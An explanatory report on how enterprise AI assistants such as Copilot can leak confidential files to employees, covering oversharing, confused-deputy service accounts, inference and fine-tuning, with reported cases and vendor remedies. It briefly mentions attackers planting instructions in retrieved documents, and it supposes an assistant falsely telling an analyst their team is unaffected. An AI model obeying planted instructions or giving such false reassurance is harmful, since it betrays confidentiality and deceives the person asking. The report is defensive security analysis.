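# Helpfulness as an access-control failure in enterprise AI assistants

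## How an enterprise assistant answers a question, and where permission comes in

An enterprise assistant is an AI system that answers employees' questions from a company's own files, messages and databases. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's Gemini Enterprise and the company-search features of ChatGPT and Claude. Their makers advertise them for everyday questions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives as examples a question about the remote-work policy and "What were the key decisions from last week's leadership meetings?" *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's launch post for the ChatGPT feature, includes the sample question "Where did we land on company goals for next year?" The answer to that question is probably not in any single document, so the assistant runs several searches across chat, mail and shared files, then writes up what it finds with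 links to the sources.

Companies keep some information from their own staff, such as salaries, disciplinary cases and planned redundancies. An assistant connected to the company's documents can reveal this information to an employee who asks a reasonable question. Access control is the part of computer security that deals with who may read or change what, so this leak is an access-control failure even though nobody has broken into anything. The assistant found the answer and gave it to the person who asked, as its makers intended, but that person should not have received it.

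Suppose a company's directors have written a reorganisation plan that closes a team of analysts in June, and they want nobody else to know before they announce it. An analyst on that team has heard a rumour and asks the assistant, "Is my team affected by the reorganisation?" The analyst is the requester, the person whose question the assistant is answering. The assistant's reply should depend on what the analyst is allowed to know, which companies usually write down in one of two forms.

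### Lists and roles

An access control list (ACL), attached to a file or other resource, records who may open it. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its glossary entry *access control list* that the list can also cover programs, and can state what each person or program may do with the resource, such as read or change it. An assistant's search index can store these lists too. In Google's *Configure access controls for custom data sources*, an administrator loading documents into Gemini Enterprise attaches to each one a "readers" field containing the identifiers of users and groups. For the reorganisation plan, the field might list five directors and the head of personnel.

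Maintaining such lists person by person is slow and error-prone. Role-based access control (RBAC) assigns permissions to job roles, and people get the permissions of the roles they hold. According to NIST's *Role Based Access Control*, David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the scheme in 1992, and it became an American national standard in 2004. Under RBAC, the company would give the director role access to the plan, and a newly promoted director could read it without anyone editing the file's settings. Companies commonly use lists and roles together.

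### One question, step by step

The analyst first signs in. An identity provider, the service that holds the company's user accounts, confirms that the person signing in has the analyst's password and perhaps a second proof, such as a code from a phone. Microsoft applies the same sign-in rules to Copilot as to its other office software, including any rule that the device must meet company standards. This check identifies the account and determines whether it may use the assistant, but not what it may read. Sign-in does only the first of three jobs that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, separates: establishing who is acting, limiting what that party may do, and governing how information may be used and released after someone has obtained it.

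Next the assistant searches an index. A modern index turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search about a reorganisation can therefore find a file called "Operating model, phase two", even if the word "reorganisation" appears nowhere in it. For Copilot, Microsoft builds one index across the whole organisation from the text files in SharePoint, its file-sharing service, and shows a result only to a user who already has access to the file. So the secret plan may well be in the index, and a filter on the results keeps it from the analyst.

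The safest common approach is for the filter to use delegated access, in which a program acts with the requester's permissions and not its own. The program also needs approval to act for that person. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* gives the example of a user called Alice who wants to open a file through an app. The storage service checks that Alice may read the file and that she or an administrator has allowed the app to read files on her behalf. The app can open the file only if both checks pass. In another of Microsoft's examples, an app holds a permission named "Files.Read.All" on behalf of a user called Tom, but it can still read only the files that Tom could open himself. If the assistant searches this way on the analyst's behalf, and only the directors can open the plan, the search will not return it.

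A program can also act under its own identity, with no user involved. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* describes an app that has its own role and "fully unconstrained access" to everything the role covers. Backups need this because they have to run at night across everybody's files. An assistant that searched this way would search every company document its own account could access, and the analyst's permissions would not limit the search unless the assistant's builders added a separate check.

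Some products combine the two. With OpenAI's *Microsoft Teams app with admin-managed sync in ChatGPT*, an administrator connects the company's Teams once, and ChatGPT receives permission to read all channel and chat messages so that it can copy the chosen ones into an index. It also copies the records of who belongs to which conversation, and when an employee asks a question, it uses them to decide which messages that employee may retrieve. Permission changes take effect only after the next refresh, so someone just removed from a confidential channel may still get answers from it until then. OpenAI also offers an ordinary Teams app, which each employee connects to a personal account. A company can run both at once, and an answer may then draw on either, but the administrator's filter on the synchronised copy does not apply to the ordinary app.

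Access control also depends on choices made at set-up. According to Google's *Configure identity provider*, an administrator must mark a data source as access-controlled when creating it and cannot turn the setting on later for an existing store.

After searching a document store, the assistant puts the most relevant passages in the language model's prompt together with the question. This process, including the search, is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Microsoft calls "grounding". Before adding the passages to the prompt, the assistant can still check permissions by comparing each passage's list of readers with the requester's identity and dropping any the requester isn't allowed to read. Once the passages are in the prompt, nothing there shows that one paragraph came from the staff handbook and the next from the directors' folder, unless someone has added labels.

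The model then writes its answer, and the assistant can inspect it before the analyst sees it. Copilot, for example, accesses the company's data again to process the model's reply before showing it to the user. *Permit* (2026), a paper on controlling what models generate, names two common methods of access control in RAG systems: filtering the documents that the search returns, and blacking out sensitive fields in the final output. Inspecting the output is much harder than filtering documents. Unlike the plan, the sentence "Yes, your team closes in June" has no ACL, so a program checking it would have to work out where the information came from.

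The requester may not be the only reader. If the analyst asks the assistant to put the answer in an email to the whole team, the permissions of everyone on the team matter too. As Zhou and Zhang put it, access to a document "need not include authority to transmit it", so the system must make a new decision each time information passes to a new party.

An assistant can also answer from what it learned in fine-tuning, without searching any files. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, and a company may use it to teach the model its vocabulary, templates and way of working. The model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can repeat it in an answer without opening a file. This risk arises when a company deliberately has a model trained on its own documents, a service that Microsoft sells as Copilot Tuning.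 It does not arise from ordinary use of the big assistants, because Microsoft does not train its general models on prompts or indexed files, and OpenAI by default does not train on business customers' data. A company that fine-tunes a model on its documents needs to check permissions before anyone asks a question. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, proposes that a user should get a fine-tuned model only if that user may open every document in its training data.

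### Recorded permission and intended permission

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic give their customers much the same assurance. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, as it stood in December 2026, states that members can retrieve only what they may already see through the connected app. Microsoft promises the same of Copilot. Anthropic adds that the customer's identity provider and the connected service, not Anthropic, determine what each connector can reach. These promises cover what the system allows a person to open (recorded permission), but not what the organisation meant that person to see (intended permission).

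The distinction is older than language models. Bishop, Engle and colleagues (2008), in *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us*, illustrate it with a hospital whose policy is that "Yasmin is authorized to read medical records for the purpose of treating patients". A computer cannot enforce that rule because it cannot tell why someone opens a record, or whether the person using Yasmin's account is Yasmin. It can enforce a rule that the account "yasmin" may read medical records, but that rule also lets Yasmin read them to sell the contents to an insurer.

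Bishop and colleagues divide policy into four layers, following earlier work by Carlson. The ideal policy, at the top, depends on the person, the action, the object and the purpose. The feasible policy, below it, is what a real system can express. The configured policy is the set of rules that administrators have entered, and the lowest layer is whatever the running system permits, including through bugs. Intended permission belongs to the ideal policy and recorded permission to the configured policy. The two can differ because of the system's limits, as in Yasmin's case, or because of neglect, as when an employee leaves and nobody removes the account's access.

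Organisations add a further cause. In *Real life challenges in access-control management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009) interviewed thirteen administrators who managed access to file systems or physical spaces, and found that the people who make the policy are different from the people who put it into effect. In the reorganisation case, for example, a director tells an assistant manager to "keep this tight", and the assistant manager picks a folder. They also report that access-control systems cannot always implement the policy an organisation wants.

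"Unauthorised" can therefore mean a breach of either recorded or intended permission. If the plan sits by mistake in a folder that all staff can open, an assistant that quotes it to the analyst complies with every recorded permission but breaches the intended one. If a manager whom the directors meant to consult is missing from the list, the assistant will withhold something the manager should have had. Answering a requester who should have been refused is a false permit, and refusing a requester who was entitled to the answer is an over-refusal. Both errors are easy to count against recorded permissions, because a program can look those up. Intended permissions are harder to use because they may exist only in a few people's heads, and those people may never have considered the case.

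### Four routes to the same answer

The analyst could get the reply "Yes, your team closes in June" in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

The plan may be in a folder open to all staff. The analyst could always have read it but did not know it was there until the assistant's search found it. This is oversharing, where recorded permissions are wider than intended. Delegated access does not help, because the permissions it passes on are already too wide.

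Alternatively, the directors may have restricted the plan properly, but the assistant searches with its own account, which can read the plan even though the analyst's account cannot. The answer then breaches both the recorded and the intended permission. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Suppose instead that the plan is restricted and the assistant searches with only the analyst's permissions. The analyst can open next year's budget, which has no line for the team after June, a director's calendar, which shows a run of meetings with employment lawyers, and a notice cancelling the lease on the team's floor. The assistant retrieves all three and concludes that the company plans to cut the team. Each document passes its permission check, but the conclusion has no list of permitted readers to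 check against. This is an example of the inference problem, in which someone can deduce a restricted fact from permitted ones.

Finally, the company may have fine-tuned the model on management documents that included the plan. The assistant can then answer without retrieving anything. Bhatt and colleagues describe a close parallel, in which Bob, who does not work in personnel, learns confidential pay policy from a model trained on personnel files. They warn that such leaks also happen by accident in normal use, and that a paraphrase reveals as much as a word-for-word copy.

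The analyst might read the same sentence in all four cases, but source links would help an investigator tell some of them apart. An answer from the open folder or from the over-privileged account should cite the plan. An inferred answer should cite the budget, the calendar and the lease, and an answer from the model's weights has no document to cite.

### Limits of the subject

The analyst is an insider, signed in to the right account, who asks an ordinary question and wants an honest answer. The analyst does not try to trick the assistant or send data outside the company. Much of the writing on AI security concerns people with worse motives. An attacker can plant instructions in a document for an assistant to retrieve. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of such threats, points out that traditional access control struggles against this because the reader may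 have every right to open the harmful document. Employees who paste company data into a public chatbot raise a different problem. They usually have the right to read the data, and the worry is about where it goes afterwards.

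## Files that too many employees can open

An assistant that respects every permission can still tell the analyst about the closure if the company has left the plan open to the wrong people. In *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness*, Microsoft tells administrators that oversharing is the largest data security risk they face when they deploy Copilot. Oversharing tends to build up gradually, because employees give one another access to files, usually for good reasons, and seldom revoke it.

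### How a private file becomes an open one

Suppose the assistant manager who looks after the reorganisation plan needs comments from a few people by Friday. The quickest way is to send a link that works for anyone in the company. The link still works the following week, and anyone who receives a forwarded copy can open the plan. (Whether the file also turns up in searches by people who never had the link depends on the product and its settings.)

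The manager might instead save the plan to a site open to "Everyone except external users". In Microsoft's software, this group includes every company account, even those of people who join years later. In Microsoft's example of oversharing, a site of sensitive HR documents is open to this group, but nobody notices as long as people have to navigate to it by hand.

Groups can also contain other groups. The manager gives access to "Planning", believing that it has eight members, but two years ago somebody added the whole analysts' group to it for a budget exercise. The sharing screen shows only the name "Planning", so the manager doesn't see that the analyst can open the file too.

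An analyst who once worked in the directors' office may still have the access that came with that job. Microsoft warns in *AI Application Security Series 1* that Copilot can bring up material from a user's previous department in this way. Role-based access control prevents this only if someone removes the old role.

The analyst could have access to the plan for years without reading it. To find it by hand, the analyst would have to suspect that it existed, guess which of perhaps thousands of sites held it, and recognise it under the title "Operating model, phase two". An assistant that searches by meaning can find the plan when the analyst just asks about the reorganisation.

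An employee can come across a secret without looking for one. Briefly's *Gartner suggests Friday afternoon Copilot ban* includes an example from Dennis Xu, an analyst at Gartner. A worker asks Copilot about organisational changes, and the response includes a confidential document about an imminent reorganisation. Fear of getting caught stops some people from opening forty folders to find a redundancy list, because they know that is snooping, but it doesn't stop someone from asking an assistant what seems an ordinary work question.

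### Why every permission check passes

In the version where the plan is on a site open to all staff, the assistant searches with the analyst's permissions and finds a passage from the plan. The filter lets the passage through because every employee is on the plan's list of readers. The analyst can open the file by clicking the citation in the answer.

The filter correctly determined that the analyst's account could open the file. Delegated access also worked, since the assistant used only the analyst's own permissions. The error is that the recorded permissions were broader than intended. An auditor who checked access against the recorded permissions would find no false permits, and the access log would show an employee reading a file they were allowed to open.

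### The reported cases

Business Insider published the best-known account in November 2024, and Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024) quotes it at length. Some customers had switched Copilot on and found that employees could use it to read an executive's inbox or sensitive HR documents. Business Insider blamed IT departments that had chosen "allow all" for, say, the company's HR software instead of selecting users. An unnamed Microsoft employee who knew of the complaints said, "All of a sudden Joe Blow can see the CEO's emails." By this account, Copilot broke no recorded permission. The employees already had the access, and Copilot was the first tool that let an average employee use it.

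Other reporting from the period describes the same pattern with different files. Matthew Finnegan wrote in Computerworld that Copilot had shown employees payroll data, confidential legal files and strategy documents, among other things, because companies had not locked down sensitive files. A Microsoft employee quoted by Windows Central, a technology news site, mentioned salary information that customers "didn't think" they had made available to staff, although the recorded permissions allowed staff to see it.

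In June 2024 the Norwegian newspaper Khrono reported that every employee of the University of Oslo had been able to open job applicants' CVs and the hiring committee's assessments of them. This is the best-documented example of an overshared file, though it did not involve an assistant. *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), by Norway's data protection regulator, Datatilsynet, reproduces part of the university's notice to the regulator. The university argued that staff would have had to actively search for the documents or come across them by chance, so it was less likely that anyone had seen them, though it could not rule that out. Datatilsynet accepts that such arguments usually carry some weight, but says they carry less in an organisation that uses Copilot, which easily brings up information from obscure places. In its experience, errors of this type are very common.

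Reports from 2025 and 2026 contain more assertions than documented cases. The layoff story that spread most widely is a comedy sketch posted on TikTok on December 1, 2026, in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a file marked "Don't Share" that her job ends in February. For the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, John (2026) asked security specialists whether such things happen. Michael Bargury, the technology chief of Zenity, which sells software for policing AI agents, replied that his company had seen "many cases" in which agents revealed material information to employees who should not have had access to it. His statement gives no company, file or date, and it leaves unclear whether the employees' own permissions were too wide or the agents had more authority than the employees did, which would be a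 different fault.

A company has little reason to announce that its staff have read the payroll, so the shortage of named cases is weak evidence that such cases are rare. But with so few named cases, nobody outside these companies can say how often an assistant has exposed sensitive information.

### Counting open files

Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report 2H 2025* reported that Copilot had accessed an average of almost three million sensitive records per customer in the first half of 2025. This is the most quoted number. Concentric AI sells a platform that finds sensitive data and flags and corrects excessive permissions.

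The same report gives an average of just over 3,000 user interactions with Copilot per organisation in that period. If the two averages describe roughly the same customers, that is nearly a thousand sensitive records per interaction. No employee reads a thousand records to get one answer, so "accessed" cannot mean that a person saw them. The count most likely includes everything Copilot's searches touched while producing an answer, perhaps with the same record counted many times. Concentric AI has described its Copilot product as monitoring the data requests that Copilot makes to answer users' questions, which fits this reading.

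The figure also includes both proper and improper access. When a payroll clerk asks Copilot to summarise the payroll, for example, Copilot accesses sensitive records as it should. The sample consists of Concentric AI's own customers. Before averaging, the company removed outliers and excluded values below 1,000, assuming those customers had already fixed the problem. Excluding low values raises the average. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025) wrongly equated the figure with 55% of all files shared externally. That percentage comes from a separate count of records that organisations had shared with outsiders.

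In the same report, an average of 57% of the records that Concentric AI's customers had shared organisation-wide contained sensitive information. In financial services and healthcare, the share was around 70%. These figures measure recorded permissions, regardless of what Copilot did. They don't show whether companies intended this access, since a company may want everybody to have a document that a scanner classes as sensitive, such as a staff directory with phone numbers. CPABC's *Proactive Steps Needed to Mitigate AI's Impact on Data Security*, a summary for accountants in British Columbia, reports an average of more than 25,000 sensitive folders per organisation exposed to all employees.

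*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey of 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365, the office suite that includes Copilot and SharePoint, at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Syskit, which sells governance software for Microsoft 365, ran the survey. Of the respondents, 41% said they had SharePoint sites open to all staff without restriction, and 33% said they had files shared with "Everyone". Three-quarters of the organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on this data, but only 43% of respondents had completed a thorough review of permissions first.

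Syskit also found that 39% of the administrators had confirmed a security incident in the previous two years that they traced to misconfiguration or excessive permissions in Microsoft 365. The question included incidents that did not involve an AI tool, so the result does not measure how often assistants leak data. Although 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, only 4% could produce a full access report for an outside auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer.

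These sources all profit when customers worry about oversharing, except CPABC, which was passing on figures to its members. They agree that widely shared sensitive files are common, and so does a regulator with no product to sell. None of them measured how much harm assistants have done with those files.

### What Microsoft recommends, and what it leaves open

Microsoft's main advice is to review permissions before switching Copilot on. Its Purview software scans a company's files for content that is broadly accessible, has no sensitivity label, or has wider permissions than its sensitivity warrants. Administrators can also scan the most important sites more closely. Site owners then tighten access and remove old grants. Correcting permissions this way is the only one of Microsoft's remedies that makes recorded permissions match intended ones, and it protects the plan from colleagues who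 look for it in a web browser as well as from the assistant.

A scan can find a payroll file that 5,000 people can open. It is much less likely to flag a reorganisation plan that thirty analysts can open through a nested group, because thirty readers is a normal number and only the directors know that these analysts shouldn't have access. Someone who knows what the file is for has to decide who should be able to open it, and often there is no such person. Of Syskit's respondents, 47% named teams, groups and sites without an owner as a key concern. Microsoft warns that tightening permissions may also affect users who had come to rely on the loose settings. Some of them were presumably entitled to what they were reading, and for them the clean-up produces over-refusals.

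Microsoft tells administrators to repeat the assessment periodically, because new files, new group members and new links bring the problem back. Estimates of how long the work takes vary. Microsoft (2025) said in an invitation to a training session for its partners that controlling oversharing could sometimes allow a company-wide launch in two to four weeks. Windows Central's source inside Microsoft thought that fixing the problem could take years. Both may be right if the first estimate covers only reducing the worst exposures and the second covers correcting every permission.

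Companies that cannot wait can restrict what the assistant searches. Microsoft's Restricted SharePoint Search limits organisation-wide search, including Copilot's, to sites that an administrator has approved. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, an article for IT staff, similarly recommends keeping Copilot away from the obvious high-risk areas first, then looking for less obvious oversharing. Restriction is quick and would keep the plan out of the analyst's answers as long as the plan's site was not on the approved list. But the plan's permissions don't change, so an analyst with a link can still open it. The assistant also becomes less useful because it can no longer find harmless documents on the excluded sites. Microsoft treats the setting as a stopgap, and in its deployment steps for smaller businesses it tells administrators who have used the setting to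 disable it later. If they do so before finishing the review, the plan can appear in the analyst's answers again.

The third tool is the sensitivity label, a marking such as "Highly Confidential" that stays attached to a file. Administrators can write a data loss prevention rule that stops Copilot from processing files with a given label. This works even where the permissions are wrong. If the plan has that label, Copilot leaves it out of the analyst's answer, although the whole company can open it.

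Labels protect only the files that have them, and most companies are far from labelling all their files. According to Fortune (2026), a survey of 3,120 respondents by Thales, which sells data security products, found that only 39% of companies could fully classify their data. CPABC puts the share of companies with accurately labelled files at just 10%. A director who saves a new plan in a hurry may well leave it unlabelled. Labels also work only if the software enforces them, which Copilot Chat failed to do for some confidential emails in early 2026.

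A rule of this kind is also blunt, because it depends on the file and not on who is asking. In Microsoft's example, a finance director asks Copilot to summarise all the quarterly reports, and the rule keeps sensitive board documents out of the summary. That is the right result if the director should not see them. But many finance directors sit on the board, and for them the rule causes an over-refusal by withholding documents they should be able to see.

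Microsoft now includes SharePoint Advanced Management, its tool for controlling sites and their content, with Copilot licences. *How SharePoint Advanced Management Impacts Copilot Governance* (Satterfield, 2025), a note for Gartner's clients, cautions that some customers may find the tool's controls too coarse. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two-thirds of organisations surveyed by CoreView, another seller of Microsoft 365 management software, had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear that it would expose confidential data.

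### Whether the assistant is at fault

Petri argues that Copilot works as designed and exposes years of neglect. Several readers of the Slashdot story agreed. One asked whether an administrator worried about Copilot would also remove the standard search commands, "find" and "grep", from every Linux server. Another compared the situation to a public fountain that dispenses poison, where taking down the sign advertising free water would not solve the problem. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, called it a problem caused by AI systems "working exactly as advertised" and noted that it was not new.

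The defence is right that no permission check failed and that correcting the permissions stops the leak, whereas switching off the assistant leaves the file open. But it goes too far if it claims that the assistant adds no risk. Staff of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) heard that claim repeatedly while they tested Copilot in spring 2024. In their report on the trial, *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365*, Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues (2024) respond with an example. An employee could in theory read every email and chat message exchanged with a colleague to judge the colleague's mood. That might take many hours, but Copilot does it in seconds. Skipenes and colleagues assumed throughout that if something is possible, somebody will do it, and with more than 70,000 users they thought it utopian to rely on telling people not to.

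Making files easier to find can greatly increase the chance that someone finds a sensitive one, even if permissions stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 employees can open the plan, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming across it in a given month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them finds it that month is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^5000, or about 5%. If an assistant raises each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, the chance that somebody finds it is over 99%. Real employees do not act independently, and one who finds the plan will tell others, which makes the first discovery matter more.

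Bargury also argues that permission systems were designed on the assumption that enough friction would deter overly curious humans, whereas agents do not get tired or frustrated. An administrator's decision ten years ago to open a site to everyone may have been tolerable in a company where hardly anyone would ever find it. Plenty of security people would reply, as a Slashdot commenter did, that this was always negligence, and that nobody can know how many employees had quietly read the CEO's mail before Copilot arrived. Even so, a company chooses when to switch on an assistant, and doing so makes every file it has overshared more likely to be found.

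Xu calls this "a known risk amplified by AI", which seems the fairest description. It also suggests that both the customer and the vendor have work to do. Datatilsynet holds organisations that adopt Copilot responsible for the data it uses, and expects Microsoft to take seriously the problems customers find. In 2024 these included the lack of fine controls, such as a way to block Copilot from users' mailboxes. Datatilsynet advised organisations to introduce the tool in small steps, for selected roles and suitable tasks. NTNU did so, and decided against giving Copilot to the whole university, partly because it judged that its files were not yet in good enough order.

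## The confused deputy: an assistant with more authority than the person asking

An assistant that searches with its own powerful account can show an analyst a reorganisation plan that only directors may open. This fault, called the confused deputy, is much older than language models, and its name comes from an accident with a compiler in the 1970s.

### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, and customers could name a file to receive its debugging output.

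Tymshare's staff wanted to know which programming language features people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let the compiler write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to the files in its own directory. But SYSX also contained BILL, which held billing information.

A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, so the operating system opened the file. The compiler then overwrote Tymshare's billing information with the debugging output.

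Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm. He considers the obvious repairs and rejects each one. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output in it. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until Tymshare added the licence.

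Changing the operating system's rules didn't solve the problem either. Each new permission made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a working program. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

In his diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence. It should have used the licence for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, but it had "no way to keep them apart". Tymshare first added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program state whose authority it was using. A request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would then correctly fail. However, some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

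### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler was using ambient authority. A program with ambient authority only has to specify a resource and an operation, without specifying which of its permissions to use. The system allows the request if any of those permissions covers it. According to a 2016 summary of *Capability Myths Demolished*, a system has no ambient authority if programs must select which authority to use each time they access something.

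*Capability Myths Demolished* by Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) explains how access control lists make the error possible. Because the list is stored with the file, a program needs a separate way to refer to the file, usually a name, which carries no permission. At Tymshare, the customer supplied the file name, and the operating system applied the compiler's permission to it.

A capability is a reference that identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. Programs cannot forge one by typing a name. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer gives it another for the output file. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler, so the compiler cannot write there on the customer's behalf. The compiler also cannot apply the wrong authority by accident, because each reference carries its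 own. Miller and colleagues call this property "No Designation Without Authority" and argue that no system based on access control lists can have it.

Most business software still uses names and lists. Anyone who connects an assistant to it has to prevent the error by other means.

### The same question asked through two accounts

A service account is an account that belongs to a program and not to a person. If the assistant reads the company's files through a powerful service account, each part of Hardy's story has a counterpart:

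| Tymshare | The company with the assistant |
|---|---|
| The customer | The analyst |
| The compiler | The assistant |
| The licence to write anywhere in SYSX | The service account's permission to read every site |
| The statistics file, which the compiler needed | The documents the assistant needs for ordinary questions |
| The billing file | The reorganisation plan |
| The file name the customer typed | The analyst's question, which leads the search to the plan |
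| Debugging output written over the billing file | An answer that contains the plan's contents |

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy using R, the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent that accesses a target for a user is a confused deputy when (user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R. In the paper's example, a user who cannot open the personnel database asks an agent that can to show all employee salaries.

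Suppose only five directors, the head of personnel and the assistant's service account may read the plan. The analyst asks, "Is my team affected by the reorganisation?" The assistant searches under its service account and finds the plan. The file service allows the read because that account has permission, and the passage goes into the prompt. The model answers, "Yes, your team closes in June." If the analyst clicks the citation, the file service refuses to open the plan because it now checks the analyst's account. The file's log shows only that the service account read the plan, so an investigator would need the assistant's log to find out who had asked.

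With delegated access, the same search leaves out the plan because the analyst is not on the plan's list of readers. The search might return a staff newsletter that mentions a review of the company's structure. The assistant should reply that the documents the analyst can open do not show whether the team is affected. After finding nothing about the team, a model could easily write "No, your team is not affected", which would also keep the plan secret but would be false.

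If a director asks the same question, the answer is "Yes, the analysts' team closes in June" under both arrangements. Everybody also gets the same answer about the holiday policy. The two arrangements give different answers only when the requester lacks a permission that the service account has, so a company that tests its assistant from a director's or an administrator's login will not see the fault.

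An assistant that uses a service account can also give the right answer if it filters the results by the requester's permissions, as OpenAI's synchronised Teams index does. This is similar to Tymshare's hat-switching call, because the program keeps its broad authority and has to specify on every request that it is acting for the analyst. The safeguard fails if a developer adds a new search tool and forgets the filter.

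### Why builders choose the wider account

Delegated access requires a signed-in user, but some agents run at night when nobody is signed in. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an agent's maker can connect it to another service with the maker's own credentials or require each user to sign in. Microsoft warns administrators that if they forbid makers' credentials, agents that run on a schedule or in the background will fail. Makers can choose either option by default.

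Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, gives further reasons to use service credentials in its documentation, *Agent identity*. A Glean agent runs by default with the permissions of whoever invokes it, but an administrator can instead give it a service credential, so that it has the same permissions for every user. Administrators can then tell the agent's actions from the person's in the audit log. Glean also notes that an agent acting for an executive may inherit all of that executive's access when the task needs only a little. For an agent with one narrow job, a narrow service account can be safer than delegated access, provided that everyone who can use the agent is allowed to see everything the account can read.

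People may also share their access through an assistant for convenience. Duffy (2026), posting in a Microsoft support forum, wanted colleagues who had no connection to ServiceNow, an IT request system, to get answers from it through an agent that used Duffy's own read-only access. Duffy eventually found a setting that allowed this. Sharing that data may have been harmless, but the same setting could also share data that the colleagues should not see.

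Notion, which makes software for shared documents, lets users share agents that can read pages the person asking cannot open. Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* gives the example of BudgetBot, which a finance team connects to its private pages and shares with department leads. The leads cannot open those pages, but they can ask BudgetBot for anything from a quick summary to the full content of a document. Notion calls this "by design". Its ordinary assistant, by contrast, acts with the permissions of the person using it.

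BudgetBot meets the formal condition for a confused deputy, but it may not go against anyone's intentions. If the finance team wants the leads to have all of this information, sharing the agent is just another way to grant read access. The danger is that people will forget they have granted it. Notion warns that someone removed from a private page may still get its contents by asking the agent. The page's sharing menu shows the agent, but the owner has to look elsewhere to see who can use it, much as "Planning" in a sharing screen concealed a group of analysts. A page's contents are available to its direct readers and to anyone who can use an agent that can read it.

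### Evidence from real companies

Few named companies have a documented leak of this kind. The closest evidence is a February post on Copilot Studio security, in which Microsoft (2026) lists ten mistakes it reports seeing in real environments. One is an agent that uses its maker's credentials, so "every user of the agent inherits the maker's permissions". Makers often choose this setting for testing and leave it in place when they publish. The post illustrates the mistakes with an imagined help desk agent, which a support worker connects to a company database and shares internally without requiring users to sign in. Microsoft says such agents are surprisingly common but gives no count and names no customer.

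Microsoft seems to consider the problem common enough to build a control for it. A July entry in its product plans (Microsoft, 2026) lists a check, now in development, that would stop makers from sharing agents that rely on makers' credentials.

*Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) describes a March 2026 incident in which an engineer at Meta followed an internal agent's faulty technical advice and exposed sensitive company and user data for about two hours to employees who would not normally have had access. Meta confirmed the incident. As Knowles describes it, this differs from a confused deputy failure because the engineer had the authority to change the system, and the agent did not read restricted data through its own account and pass it on.

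### When the requester is several people

Delegated access assumes a single requester, but in a group chat other people also read the reply. If a director asks about the reorganisation in a channel that includes the analyst, an assistant using the director's permissions may read the plan and post the answer where the analyst can see it. The assistant was right to use the director's permissions for the search, but it did not check whether everyone else in the channel was allowed to see the answer.

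Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Tag, which puts Claude in shared Slack channels. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* concludes that when several people are steering Claude, no one person's permissions would always be the right ones to apply. Claude therefore has its own accounts, and administrators decide what it can access in each channel. It has a separate identity in each private channel and one shared identity across public channels. Because Claude does not use anyone's personal login in these channels, someone asking it a question there cannot get it to open a director's private documents.

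The drawback is that permissions now belong to the channel, so a member who cannot open a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the administrator has given that channel access. Anthropic calls this unusual but necessary for agents that work with teams. It says that administrators can limit a channel's access to suit its least-privileged member, and the Cloud Security Alliance similarly recommends limiting an agent to what everyone in the audience may see. With that limit, the assistant cannot use the plan at all in a channel that includes both directors and the analyst. A director can instead ask about the plan in a direct message, where Claude uses that person's own connections. Anthropic also plans a check that would require both the channel and the requesting user to have permission.

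In ChatGPT, an OpenAI agent can use the requester's own connection to an app if the app supports it. In Slack, the agent generally relies on a shared connection or one that the builder set up, because Slack cannot pause the agent while each user signs in (OpenAI, *Workspace agents security overview*, 2026). An employee could therefore ask the same agent the same question in both places and get answers based on different permissions.

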